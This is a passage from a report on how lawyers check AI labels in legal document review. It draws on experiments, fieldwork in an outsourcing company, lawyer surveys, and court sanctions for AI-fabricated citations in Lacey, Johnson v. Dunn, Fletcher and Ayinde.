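The AI's label and citations were both on the screen from the start, so the Stanford trial doesn't show which of them helped. Other experiments suggest the form of assistance matters. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI-generated highlights cut the time they took by 30% without a measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, and combining them with highlights saved less time than highlights alone.

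One possible reason is that a highlight leads directly to the original text, while a careful reader has to check a summary against the document. For the sales director's email, a tool could highlight the sentences that paraphrase the company lawyer's advice, and the reviewer would still have to decide whether they were privileged. But she might skip the sentences the tool hadn't highlighted, and the experiment's quality measures may not have caught that kind of mistake.

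In an earlier study, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work without knowing who had used it. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. The tasks were drafting assignments, so this experiment is weaker evidence about document review than the other two.

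Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's wrong recommendation. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including one in which clinicians chose antidepressants. They also cite evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when the explanation helps them check the facts. For document review, this favours showing the reviewer the relevant passage rather than a fluent account of why the AI chose its label.

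### Seeing the AI's answer before or after deciding

A reviewer who sees the AI's "not privileged" label before reading an email may read it less carefully. If she decides first and sees the label afterwards, the team has a record of her independent judgment and can examine any disagreement. This takes longer because the label can't speed up her first reading.

The second stage of the Redgrave test followed this order, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. The expert first coded the sample without seeing the AI's answers. He then re-examined 151 documents that he had rejected but the AI had marked responsive, this time with the AI's reasons and citations. He changed ten to responsive, and Cameron reports that the expert moved another six to "borderline". He kept his original decision on the rest, so he didn't just defer to the AI.

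The expert did not see the AI's reasons for rejecting documents he had marked responsive, so his second look could add documents to his list but not remove any. The experiment also did not include an expert who reread the same documents without the AI's reasons, for comparison. People sometimes change their minds on a second reading, as the state archivist did, so some of the ten changes might have happened without the AI.

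Cameron proposes running the test in both directions, with an independent expert judging whether each change was right. He reported in June 2026 that nobody had yet done this. None of the trials described here randomly varied whether document reviewers saw the AI's label before or after deciding, or whether they saw its reasons.

The manufacturer's lawyers could run a small version themselves, using 600 emails that a senior lawyer has already coded for privilege, including 60 that the AI labelled wrongly. They could divide the reviewers at random into three groups. One group would see the AI's label before deciding, another would see it after making an initial decision, and the third would never see it. The lawyers could then compare how many of the 60 mistakes each group corrected, how many correct labels it changed, and how long it took.

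The closest evidence on this kind of work comes from officials' checks of government records for sensitive information before release. Larooij and Graus cite research in which software predictions substantially improved reviewers' speed and accuracy. But the average improvement doesn't show what happens to the documents that the software gets wrong.

### Checking samples and adding a second AI

Even if AI labels influence reviewers, someone who hasn't seen the labels can estimate how many mistakes remain. For example, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of software engineering research, used language models to help decide which papers to include. The author checked the models' decisions and corrected those that seemed wrong. A second person then coded random samples without seeing the models' answers. The model had excluded two of the 53 papers that the second person would have included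 based on their titles and abstracts.

The error rate was about 4%, but with only 53 papers the true rate could be as high as 13%. The exercise didn't compare sampling with checking every paper, so it doesn't show which is better. It does show how a small blind sample can measure the errors that remain when the main checker has seen the AI's answers.

Some teams may prefer to have a second AI check the first. Larooij and Graus tested several versions of this. In one, the model classified a sentence, a second copy criticised the answer, and a third settled any disagreement. When they added these steps to the small model's best prompt, recall fell from 80% to 46%, while precision rose only from 54% to 56%. With Gemini, recall fell from 76% to 73%.

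These copies were the same model and the later ones saw the earlier answer, so they weren't independent checkers. The result also depends on the rule for settling disagreements. If the aim is to avoid disclosing privileged emails, the software could send a lawyer every email that either copy flags. The lawyer would have more to read, but the second copy couldn't clear an email that the first had correctly flagged.

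### What short trials leave out

The Stanford experiment lasted four hours, including training. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that people might come to rely on the assistant too much or too little after weeks or months of use, and they plan a year-long study with the court. The Redgrave reviewers each worked about 47 hours over seven business days, which is still short compared with a review that lasts for months. Teams could check for fatigue by comparing blind samples from the first and last weeks.

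The students also had little to lose, because they received a $100 gift card whether or not they caught a defect. A lawyer who signs a discovery response could face sanctions, and fear of them might make her check more carefully. It might also make her withhold too many documents as privileged, because disclosing a privileged one by mistake seems worse than withholding an ordinary business email. A production deadline could instead lead her to accept the AI's labels to finish on time.

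The rarity of privileged documents is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. In the Stanford trial, about one in 16 of the requirements that students judged had a defect. Among the manufacturer's 85,000 unflagged documents, only one in 850 was privileged. At 40 to 70 documents an hour, a reviewer would find one about every 12 to 21 hours. After two days of correct "not privileged" labels, that reviewer may be much less alert than a student who finds a defect in every other case.

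A realistic test of 50 such emails would require people to read about 42,500 documents, which could take 600 to 1,000 hours. Planting the 50 emails among 1,000 documents would take much less time, but reviewers would then see one in every 20 documents and might start to expect them. The lawyers could instead hide a few among each week's ordinary documents and add up the results over several months.

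## What field studies and surveys report about review work

Experiments that last a few hours can't show how people check documents after months on the job, when a manager is tracking their hours and they have a client to satisfy. Fieldwork and surveys offer some evidence on this, although none of the researchers described here watched reviewers check an AI's labels in a live case. The most detailed account of working conditions comes from an Indian outsourcing company and dates from before language models were in common use. Staff there had little chance to question instructions. Senior lawyers describe much more freedom to decide what to check and how.

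### Inside an outsourcing company

Law firms and companies often send routine legal work, including document review, to outside providers. Lawyers in India cost about a fifth as much as lawyers in the client's country. In *On the Shoulders of Automation*, Chatterjee (2023) describes the 12 months he spent in a mid-level job at one of the largest Indian providers in 2018 and 2019 to study the work from the inside. He also interviewed current and former colleagues.

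The company had a corporate division and a litigation support division. Chatterjee worked in the corporate division, mostly on contracts for a consumer goods company. Litigation reviewers probably shared the conditions he saw, but he didn't see their coding decisions. The company was using chatbots to help the client's managers with routine contracts, and it was testing facial recognition on its doors. He doesn't mention any AI that classified documents.

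Each day began with a call. A junior employee had turned the client's emails into a list of tasks, and managers asked people to "volunteer" for each one and estimate how long it would take. People risked a rebuke for being slow if they guessed too high, or for a bad estimate if they guessed too low. Nobody could go home until the team had finished the tasks due that day.

Scanners at the doors recorded how long each person spent at work, and the company didn't pay for time in the canteen or the toilets. On a typical day about a fifth of the staff stayed late to make up lost hours. Cameras had a view of the screens, and programs on every computer tracked activity. Managers' yearly bonuses were cut in proportion to the overtime on their projects, which gave them a reason to want the same work done in fewer hours.

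These records show how long people worked, but not whether they made good decisions. A reviewer who reads the rest of the sales director's email thread to check whether one paragraph paraphrases legal advice will look slower than a colleague who accepts the AI's label. If a firm wants reviewers to overrule the AI, it has to give them time to do so.

The company also rated its staff out of five, usually between 3.1 and 3.9, without telling them which manager had rated them. Employees could contest a rating, but Chatterjee found only one senior colleague who could remember a meeting that was decided in the employee's favor. Managers justifying a low score might say that the platform had probably recorded a high error rate. Reviewers who can't find out which of their decisions were counted as errors can't learn from them or show that they were right.

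### Whether reviewers can question instructions

For clients with sensitive data, the company put the project team in a walled-off room that staff called the "fishbowl". The team couldn't bring phones in or talk to anyone outside the project during office hours. Managers used transfers to the fishbowl as punishment, and other employees assumed that anyone who took a job there directly must badly need the money. If litigation teams worked the same way, the people reading the most sensitive documents would have few colleagues to ask for help and good reason to avoid upsetting their managers.

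Chatterjee's discussion of instructions relies on a 2016 study of Indian legal outsourcing by Noronha, D'Cruz and Kuruvilla. They reported that workers "had to blindly follow client instructions" and needed the client's approval to change how they worked. Clients also split cases into small tasks, so workers had little sense of the whole case. A reviewer in this position might see a competitor's nickname in several emails without knowing that it mattered. Even if she knew, nobody could add it to the search terms until the client agreed.

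Staff did have some ways to pass on what they learned. On long projects they kept a record of the legal positions the client had taken in earlier negotiations, with comments and tips for whoever came next. A review team could keep a similar record of difficult coding decisions.

Reporting a serious problem was riskier. During a pay dispute, an employee at another of the company's offices accused managers of deliberately overbilling a client. When that achieved nothing, the employee sent the evidence to the client and resigned. The company paid significant damages, then used the episode to teach its staff how not to handle internal data.

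Chatterjee wrote the study to help legal workers organise, and a manager or client would probably have described the same office differently. Conditions in the office also varied, and one of his own projects required real legal judgment. A year at one company can't show how common these practices are in 2026, or whether close monitoring made anyone's work less accurate. But it suggests that a supervising lawyer who hears no complaints from an outsourced team shouldn't assume the team has found no problems.

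### Litigators who set the method

Senior lawyers had far more influence in the TREC Legal Track, whose accuracy results helped persuade courts to accept TAR. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) draws on 102 documents and seven interviews with organisers to reconstruct how lawyers and computer scientists designed the tests between 2006 and 2011.

The idea came from Jason Baron, a lawyer at the US National Archives. In a lawsuit against tobacco companies, 25 archivists and lawyers had spent six months reading roughly 200,000 White House emails that matched keywords. They had no time left to sample the other 19.8 million. Baron wanted a better search method than keywords and a way to measure whether it worked.

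From 2008, the organisers appointed experienced litigators as "Topic Authorities", who told the competing teams what counted as relevant, answered their questions, and made the final decisions on the documents used to score them. The teams came to believe that more time with the litigators led to better results, and some blamed their low recall on having asked too few questions. The litigators criticised teams that had no systematic plan for defining relevance, or that cared more about testing one technique than about finding the documents.

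A lawyer who writes a prompt today has a similar job, but a language model given a vague prompt will usually label the document without asking what she meant. A team of people could have asked whether "Bob's list" counted as price information.

The litigators checked some of the labels that law students and professional reviewers had assigned, and were surprised by the "flagrant errors" they found. They could find them because the organisers had given them a sample to review and the power to overturn earlier decisions. The organisers also had people sample documents that every team had rejected.

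The Legal Track is good evidence that lawyers can set and test a review method when they have time, authority and help from people who understand sampling. It is weaker evidence that their definitions of relevance were right, because the litigator who explained the topic also judged the results. A high score meant that the software had reproduced the litigator's view.

Few lawsuits could match these conditions. The project took years and involved many organisations, and the litigators had roughly the same professional standing as the computer scientists and so could criticise them freely. The history also relies heavily on the organisers' documents and memories. Delgado discloses that he had worked for an e-discovery company and played a minor part in its 2008 and 2009 entries.

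### One lawyer's account of privilege review

Bryan M. Marra of Arnold & Porter wrote the account, mentioned earlier, of using AI for privilege review on roughly 500,000 documents. A lawyer spent nearly two weeks recording whose side each person and firm was on. This work took about as long as training a TAR model, though it didn't involve writing a prompt.

A mistake at this stage could affect many documents. If the manufacturer's lawyers recorded a competitor's consultant as their own client's adviser, the tool might treat every email to him as privileged.

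After the tool had run, people used various signs of privilege to choose samples of the documents it had marked privileged and not privileged, then checked those samples. Documents in the uncertain categories needed fuller reading. Relativity's guide to the tool, *aiR for Privilege*, lists "limited manual privilege review" as a step before production, whereas Marra found that the results required "significant human review". The two descriptions may refer to different amounts of work on different collections, but a firm that relied on the guide to plan its staffing could run short of reviewers just before a deadline.

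Marra estimated his 75% saving against a full review by contract lawyers, which would have taken about 7,100 to 12,500 hours at 40 to 70 documents an hour. The comparison is fair for firms that still review for privilege one document at a time, as he says many do by default. But he also warns that other software might be cheaper, partly because Relativity charges for each document.

He gives no recall figure and doesn't report how many documents people read or how often they overruled the tool. Arnold & Porter treats human review as part of the supervising lawyer's professional responsibility. The account is evidence of what one large firm thought that responsibility required, but without error rates, nobody can tell whether the checks were sufficient.

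### Tasks that lawyers keep for people

For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals for 60 to 75 minutes each. The participants averaged 16.5 years in the profession, and 20 of them used commercial AI assistants. They included general counsel, practising lawyers and law teachers, but nobody whose listed job was document review.

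The researchers asked which tasks participants would not want AI to do. Many wanted people to write the final version of a legal document, or at least to review it before it went out. Some also wanted people to handle strategy and client relationships. One participant wouldn't rely on AI to read judicial opinions, because a summary might leave out something useful for an argument. A few would let AI do any task if a person supervised.

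A final human check is a stronger safeguard in drafting than in document review, because a lawyer reading a finished contract sees all of it, but a lawyer approving a production doesn't see the documents the AI left out.

Participants' views on careful reading didn't always match their reported habits. Several stressed that small words can change a document's meaning, and one called skimming "an invitation to [make] mistakes". Yet 15 of the 22 said they relied on skimming often or very often when reading long documents. One lawyer said that lawyers must read every word and called a tool that greyed out less important words "totally useless", but used AI summaries to get an overview of documents. That lawyer may then have read the full text, but the researchers couldn't check because they didn't observe anyone at work.

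Of the 14 participants who compared the greyed-out text with an AI summary, ten preferred the greyed-out text, partly because they could still see what the software had played down. This might also help a document reviewer notice a sentence of legal advice that the AI had treated as unimportant. But participants saw only a demonstration, which used computing research papers instead of legal documents. The interviewers had also helped develop some of the tools, so some participants may have been polite about them.

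One or two participants also said they had tested new tools on questions they could already answer, or had compared the output with earlier work. Planting known privileged emails in a review applies the same idea.

### What surveys report about checking

The Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner's *Generative AI Use in the Legal Profession* (2026) reports results from a 2025 survey of lawyers in Victoria, Australia.

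| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Agreed that lawyers must ensure their use of AI meets professional obligations | 95.5% |
| Had AI guidelines at work | 42% |
| Had not read the courts' guidelines or the regulator's statement on AI | 60% |
| Used AI in legal practice | 36.7% |
| AI users who said they took steps to ensure accuracy | 88.7% |
| AI users who had received AI training in the past year | 72.3% |

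Nearly everyone accepted the duty, but most, including close to half of those who used AI, had not read the official guidance on how to meet it. They may still have checked their work carefully, since lawyers don't need a guideline to know they should verify citations.

The 88.7% figure is harder to interpret. "Taking steps to ensure accuracy" could describe both a lawyer who reads every document and one who glances at a few. Respondents also knew that their regulator was asking, which may have encouraged reassuring answers. The figure covers every use of AI, including research and client communication, which were more common than document review.

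The most common check was to compare the AI's answer with other sources. That works well for legal research, but no outside source can confirm that an email is "not responsive". To check that, someone has to read the email and know what the other side asked for.

Respondents considered document review less risky than preparing court documents or analysing contracts. This may be because courts have publicly punished lawyers for citing invented cases, while a responsive email that the AI discards may never be noticed. If so, lawyers may check document review less carefully even though its mistakes are harder to detect.

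Surveys that measure only AI use provide little information about review work. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. ChatGPT was the most popular tool, used by 63% of those who used AI. The announcement doesn't give the number of respondents or any figures on checking AI output.

National Law Review points out that the often-repeated claim that 97% of lawyers use AI comes from a survey of 72 people. If they had been a random sample of all lawyers, the true figure would probably be between about 90% and 99%. The much lower figures from Victoria and Texas suggest that the larger problem was an unrepresentative sample, which surveying more lawyers of the same kind would not have fixed.

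### Comparing answers with records

Researchers could learn more by comparing what reviewers say with the review platform's log. Suppose the manufacturer's reviewers report that they always read an email in full before accepting the AI's label, but the log shows that they closed a third of the long emails within five seconds. The researchers would have good reason to doubt the survey answers. They would still need an independent lawyer to re-read a sample of the emails, without seeing the labels, to learn whether the quick decisions were wrong more often.

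Reviewers may change their behaviour if they expect managers to use the log against them. Chatterjee's colleagues went through doors in twos and threes so that the scanners wouldn't record their breaks, and a reviewer could similarly leave an email open while doing something else. The researchers could reduce this risk by withholding individual records from managers and reporting only group results. They would also need to include both outsourced teams and law firms, because a reviewer who can walk into a partner's office with a question may check very differently from one working under close observation.

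## What failures show about who is held responsible

Review logs usually stay inside a firm or its vendor, so outsiders rarely learn how a mistake passed from one person to the next. They can learn more after a public failure, when a judge makes the lawyers explain under oath who did what. The best-documented recent failures are invented citations in court filings. That work passed through stages similar to those in document review. One lawyer used the AI, others built on the result, and someone signed it. Judges have punished lawyers who failed to check the work when they should have, including some who didn't know a colleague had used AI.

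### The first thousand documents

A 2017 failure at Wells Fargo involved document review with ordinary software. Gary Sinderbrand, a former employee of the bank, was suing his brother Steven, who also worked there, for defamation in New Jersey. The bank wasn't a party to the case, but Gary subpoenaed it for Steven's emails. According to CU Times' *Wells Fargo Data Breach Was Blunder by Lawyer* (2017), the bank hired the law firm Bressler, Amery & Ross and agreed to search four employees' mailboxes. An outside vendor ran the search terms, and Angela Turiano, the firm's lawyer in charge, reviewed the results in the vendor's software. In a statement quoted by the eDiscovery Daily Blog, she said she did this personally, to remove confidential and privileged emails.

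The software displayed only a limited number of documents at a time, but Turiano thought she was looking at the complete set. "I only reviewed the first thousand documents", she said in an affidavit quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo Data Breach Was Blunder by Lawyer* (2017). The production included names, Social Security numbers and financial details of tens of thousands of Wells Fargo's wealthiest clients, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer's e-discovery error led to release of confidential info*.

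The documents went out on 6 July, and Sinderbrand's lawyer in a related New York case told the bank about the problem two weeks later. The *New York Times* published the story the next day. Mintz's *Monkey See… Now, How NOT To Do* (2017) notes that the bank's lawyer had produced the documents without a protective order or confidentiality agreement, so there was no agreed procedure for getting them back. Mintz's *Wells Fargo PII Epic Fail Chapter II* (2017) recounts that the bank had to ask a New York judge to bar Sinderbrand from using them, and that the judge granted a temporary restraining order on 26 July. It is unclear whether any court or regulator penalised Turiano or the vendor.

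A second lawyer could have re-read all thousand documents and found nothing wrong, because the problem lay in the documents Turiano never saw. Comparing the number of documents the search returned with the number she had coded would have worked better. If the search returned more, some had not been reviewed, and the vendor could have set the software to block their export.

AI review needs the same safeguard. Suppose the manufacturer's AI tool can't process a spreadsheet and leaves the privilege field for that file blank. If the team exports everything not marked "privileged", the customers receive a spreadsheet that neither a person nor the AI has reviewed.

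### Contract reviewers and spot checks

In 2011 J-M Manufacturing sued its former law firm, McDermott Will & Emery, for malpractice, alleging that the firm had wrongly handed over 3,900 privileged documents from a privilege review of 250,000 electronic records. eDiscovery Daily Blog's *eDiscovery Case Update* reports that the amended complaint named three vendors, Navigant Consulting, Stratify and Hudson Legal, which McDermott had hired to filter the documents for potential privilege and help review them.

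J-M blamed both the contract lawyers who coded the documents and the McDermott lawyers who checked the coding. ABA Journal's *Malpractice Suit Targets Quality of BigLaw's Temporary Lawyers* quotes J-M's claim that the contract lawyers "negligently performed their duties". J-M's complaint also alleged that McDermott's own lawyers did only limited spot-checks, without reviewing the coding thoroughly or doing a further privilege review.

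If the allegation is right, at least 1.6% of the documents produced were privileged, a far higher share than in the manufacturer's case. A random sample of 300 would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one privileged document. The checker would still have had to recognise it as privileged, but checking a small sample could have given McDermott a strong warning before the documents were handed over.

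J-M's new lawyers asked for the documents back. According to the eDiscovery Daily Blog, the relator, a whistleblower suing on the government's behalf, refused. The relator argued that J-M had waived privilege because McDermott had already done two privilege reviews. An opponent can argue that documents cleared twice were released on purpose, although Rule 502(b) protects a party that took reasonable steps, and two reviews sound more careful than one. A client is therefore better off if its lawyers can show what each review tested and found.

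These were allegations, and McDermott may have had good answers to them. Law360's *Avoiding Inadvertent Production* (2011) reports that the two sides were still fighting in September 2011, and it is unclear how the case ended. The case therefore shows whom a client chose to blame, but it is weak evidence of who was at fault.

### One outline and two law firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Jacquelyn Lacey and her insurer disputed whether documents it had withheld were privileged. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master. In April 2025, Lacey's lawyers at Ellis George and K&L Gates had a week to write a short brief on whether Wilner should inspect some of the documents himself.

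The lawyers' sworn statements show how each of them relied on someone else to check the citations:

| April 2025 | What happened | What the lawyer assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, emails an outline he had prepared partly with AI tools, including Google Gemini | The people drafting the brief would check its citations |
| 11 April | A K&L Gates associate sends round a draft, having verified only the cases he found himself | Copeland's citations had already been checked |
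| 12 April | A K&L Gates partner gives general comments | Someone would check the citations before filing |
| 13 April | Copeland says his firm will finalise and file the brief | The checking was complete |

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. A check of five random citations would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one of the nine, although a few of those only had the wrong page number.

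Wilner couldn't find two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers. Later that day they sent a revised brief that removed those two errors but contained about half a dozen others. The K&L Gates associate had checked only the replacement text. His covering email thanked Wilner for catching the errors and didn't mention AI. He says he didn't know AI had been used, but Copeland did. Wilner thought this second failure was perhaps the worst, because the lawyers had already been warned.

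A review team can make the same mistake. Suppose the customers' lawyers return one email into which the sales director pasted legal advice. If the manufacturer's lawyers only change that email's code to "privileged", they will leave any similar emails in the production. They need to find out why the screen missed it and search for others like it.

K&L Gates argued that it should not be sanctioned. It blocked lawyers without specific training from using AI tools, and neither of its two lawyers who worked on the brief had access. The firm also hadn't signed or filed the brief. But its policy controlled only which tools its own lawyers could use, and the AI-generated research arrived in an email from a trusted colleague at another firm.

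Wilner rejected the argument. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them, with each liable for the full amount, struck the briefs, and denied Lacey's request for the documents. He didn't sanction any individual because he considered it "a collective debacle" and accepted the lawyers' apologies as sincere. Lacey had done nothing wrong and paid none of the money, but she lost her chance to get the documents through that motion.

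### A senior lawyer's additions

The 2025 sanctions order in *Johnson v. Dunn*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, separates the lawyers' roles more sharply. The firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a claim by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. William Cranford, one of the firm's lawyers, drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, added citations he had obtained from ChatGPT and returned the drafts. Cranford corrected grammar and typos, then signed and filed the motions.

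Senior lawyers normally review junior lawyers' work and catch their mistakes. Here the senior lawyer, Reeves, introduced the mistakes, after the stage when anyone expected to find them. Cranford said he didn't usually check citations that his supervisors added, and in one draft Reeves's additions weren't marked as changes. The other supervisor, William Lunsford, never read the first motion. He looked only briefly at the second because Reeves had already reviewed it.

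Johnson's lawyers reported five false citations eight days after Butler Snow filed the first motion. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, she also made them send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their firm.

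Manasco held Cranford and Lunsford responsible even though they didn't know ChatGPT had been used, because Cranford had signed the motions and Lunsford had let him add Lunsford's name. She thought even a spot check by Cranford would have exposed the problem. But she released two other Butler Snow lawyers named on the motions. One had only been copied on the emails, and Cranford had added the other's name by mistake. Being named was therefore not enough to make a lawyer responsible if they had no part in the work and hadn't agreed to be named.

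Cranford had the citations in front of him and could have looked them up in minutes, so it would be a stretch to call him a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control.

Manasco also released the firm, Butler Snow. Since June 2023 it had warned its lawyers about false AI output, required written permission to use such tools for research and told them to check the results fully. After the errors were discovered, it paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to verify more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. Morgan Lewis found no other fabrications. Manasco concluded that Butler Snow had acted reasonably, but she counted the same policy against Reeves because he had ignored its warnings.

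The policy may have been less effective than it looked. Lunsford, who led the practice group, said he had never received a request to use ChatGPT. Reeves was meanwhile using it for background research on witnesses and prison policies. If a firm receives no requests in almost two years, it should find out whether its lawyers are not using the tool or are using it without submitting requests.

Butler Snow also benefited because both motions were discovery motions. Rule 11, which covers most court filings but not discovery motions, makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. Because the rule didn't apply, Manasco relied on the court's inherent power, which required conduct at least equivalent to bad faith, and she considered the firm's conduct separately from its lawyers'. If Rule 11 had applied, the same policy might not have protected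 the firm.

Rule 26(g) covers responses to document requests. It doesn't require bad faith, but it directs sanctions at the signer or the client. A firm with a weak review process could therefore avoid a penalty under that rule even if the lawyer who signed for it is penalized.

### When one lawyer does everything

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals fined attorney Heather Hersh $2,500. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) found that Hersh had used AI to write much or all of a reply brief and had failed to check it. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Only Hersh had signed the brief, and the order imposed no penalty on her firm.

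Many of the false quotations came with citations to real cases, so a reader who only confirmed that the cases existed would have missed the false quotations. To catch them, someone had to open each case and look for the quoted words. Similarly, a document reviewer can confirm that the passage an AI cites is in the email and still accept the wrong label.

Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the databases she named and couldn't find the quotations. She did not admit to using AI until they asked her directly, and even then said it had only helped to organise her arguments. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have been more lenient if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

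In 2025 a magistrate judge had already found that the attorney acted recklessly in another case. As her firm's managing attorney, she swore that it had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. The Fifth Circuit brief suggests that the steps either weren't applied to her own work or didn't change it. A judge who accepts a firm's promise to improve its document review might reasonably ask for a sample of its later work to check whether it has.

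The Fifth Circuit considered requiring every lawyer to certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked any AI-generated text. It dropped the idea in 2024 after many commenters said that existing rules already required accuracy. That makes sense for punishment, since a false quotation is just as misleading if a person made it up. But *Lacey* shows that disclosure can help inside a team. If Copeland had marked his outline "AI research, not checked", the associate would probably have looked up the cases.

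### The duties of firm leaders

English judges have put more emphasis on the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers. In *Ayinde*, a case against the London borough of Haringey, a very junior barrister working with Haringey Law Centre cited five fictitious cases. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the solicitors dismissed these as "cosmetic errors". Mr Justice Ritchie couldn't establish whether AI had produced the fake citations, but he ordered the legal team to pay wasted costs, the expense their conduct had caused, and referred them to their regulators.

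The lawyers' liability therefore didn't depend on proving that anyone had used AI. In a document-review dispute, even if the provider had withdrawn the model or the firm had deleted its prompts, the other side could still argue that the lawyers had failed to check the result, whatever had caused the mistake.

A more senior court then considered *Ayinde* together with a second case of false citations (High Court, *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank*, 2025). It decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers. But it said that law firm partners and heads of chambers must take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone understands their duties when using AI (New Law Journal, *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases*, 2025). In future cases of this kind, judges will ask whether they took those measures. Edge (2025), writing for the barristers'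 chambers 11KBW, expects courts to be less forgiving of firms and chambers that haven't provided adequate guidance and training.

"Effective" is a harder standard to meet than "practical." Butler Snow could show that it had taken the practical step of sending its policy to every lawyer, but it is less clear that the policy was effective, since an assistant practice group leader ignored it twice in a week. For document review, a firm could support its claim with results, such as how many planted privileged emails its reviewers caught.

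### What reduced the blame

| Case | How the mistake entered | Main consequences | Who escaped a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Lawyer saw only part of the set | Restraining order on the recipient | Unclear |
| *J-M* | Contract lawyers' coding, allegedly | Client sued the firm | Unclear |
| *Lacey* | Partner's AI outline | Two firms paid $31,100, client lost the motion | Individual lawyers |
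| *Johnson* | Supervisor's ChatGPT citations | Three lawyers reprimanded, removed and referred to the bar | The firm and two uninvolved lawyers |
| *Fletcher* | Signer's AI draft | Signer fined $2,500 | Her firm |
| *Ayinde* | Fictitious cases of unknown origin | Wasted costs and referrals to regulators | No one faced contempt proceedings |

A written policy helped Butler Snow but not K&L Gates, even though K&L Gates had the stricter technical control. This is partly because K&L Gates's lawyers had a second chance to find the errors after Wilner's email and didn't take it. The judges also differed in approach, as Wilner considered what the two firms had done together, while Manasco examined Butler Snow's own conduct. Two cases before two judges are too few for a firm to count on its policy as a defence, and a policy makes things worse for an individual who breaks it.

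Not knowing about the AI gave little protection to anyone who was supposed to check the work. Cranford, Lunsford and K&L Gates were held responsible even though they didn't know. The two lawyers Manasco released didn't know either, but she released them because they had played no part in the motions. A lawyer who signs for a document production would be unwise to rely on not knowing that a vendor had replaced human reviewers with a language model. The lawyer can ask the vendor in writing, and if the vendor gives a false answer, there will at least be evidence that the lawyer asked.

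A separate checking stage didn't help when nobody did the checking, and it may have made things worse in *Lacey* and *Johnson*, because each lawyer was less careful on the assumption that another had looked or would look. One remedy is to require a named person to record which items she checked and how. For the manufacturer's production, the signer would learn very little from "quality control complete", but she could decide whether to hold the production back if the record read "I read 400 of the unflagged emails without seeing the AI's labels and found two privileged ones."

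Honesty helped in some cases. Wilner spared the individual lawyers in *Lacey* partly because they were candid, and Hersh's evasiveness made her position worse. But the lawyers in *Johnson* also admitted their mistakes and apologised, and they received the heaviest individual penalties of the three American cases. Manasco thought the modest fines other judges had imposed were not deterring anyone. So the penalty may depend as much on the judge, and on how many similar cases there have already been, as on what the lawyer did.

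None of the three American sanctions orders penalised the company that supplied the AI. Clients were more exposed to harm. Lacey lost her motion, and J-M said that its opponent had J-M's privileged documents and wouldn't return them. Sanctions on lawyers can discourage future mistakes without making up for a client's loss.

### Why missing documents rarely lead to a case

*Fletcher* cites a public database that had counted 239 American cases of lawyers filing AI hallucinations by February 2026. The database counts court orders, and judges can write orders only about mistakes that someone finds, so the count doesn't show that AI is more dangerous in legal research than in document review.

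An invented citation is unusually easy to find because the opponent and the judge both read the document it appears in, and either can look it up. Wilner noticed a problem on the day he received the brief. The judges in these cases could also demand much stricter checking than anyone could in a large review, because a lawyer can look up all 27 citations in a brief but can't read every document discarded in a large review.

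Spot checks are also less useful for privilege review than for citations. Checking five random citations would very probably have exposed the problem in *Lacey*. One in 850 of the manufacturer's 85,000 unflagged documents is privileged, so a random sample of five would have about a 0.6% chance of including a privileged one. A judge who expects a quick spot check of an AI privilege review would be asking for a test that the review would almost always pass, even if it had missed privileged documents.

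A privileged email sent by mistake is somewhat harder to detect than a false citation, because only the recipient sees it. The recipient may say nothing, or may return it under an agreement that avoids any argument about how it got out. The Wells Fargo disclosure became public because Sinderbrand's side told the *Times*. If the parties had just exchanged letters and deleted the files, outsiders would not know about the thousand-document limit.

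A responsive email that the AI wrongly discards is harder still to discover, since the other side never receives it. The search fault in the Serious Fraud Office's G4S prosecution took about two years to emerge, even though the defence had the search terms. With AI review, the other side may have neither the prompt nor the error rates. If the email surfaces later, perhaps from a former employee, the other side can't tell whether the model rejected it, a reviewer did, or the search terms removed it before anyone looked. The case may then settle, and the producing side will have no reason to publish what went wrong.

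The number of sanctions over AI document review is a poor measure of how often it fails. Judges could collect better evidence of failures without waiting for a scandal.

When a party corrects an incomplete production, as Rule 26(e) already requires, the judge could ask it to report at which stage the documents were lost, whether a person or software made the decision, and how someone discovered the mistake. Lawyers would resist if the report could be used against them in a malpractice claim. The judge could offer some protection by limiting how opponents may use the report, and could reserve sanctions for those who skipped the checks or hid the error.
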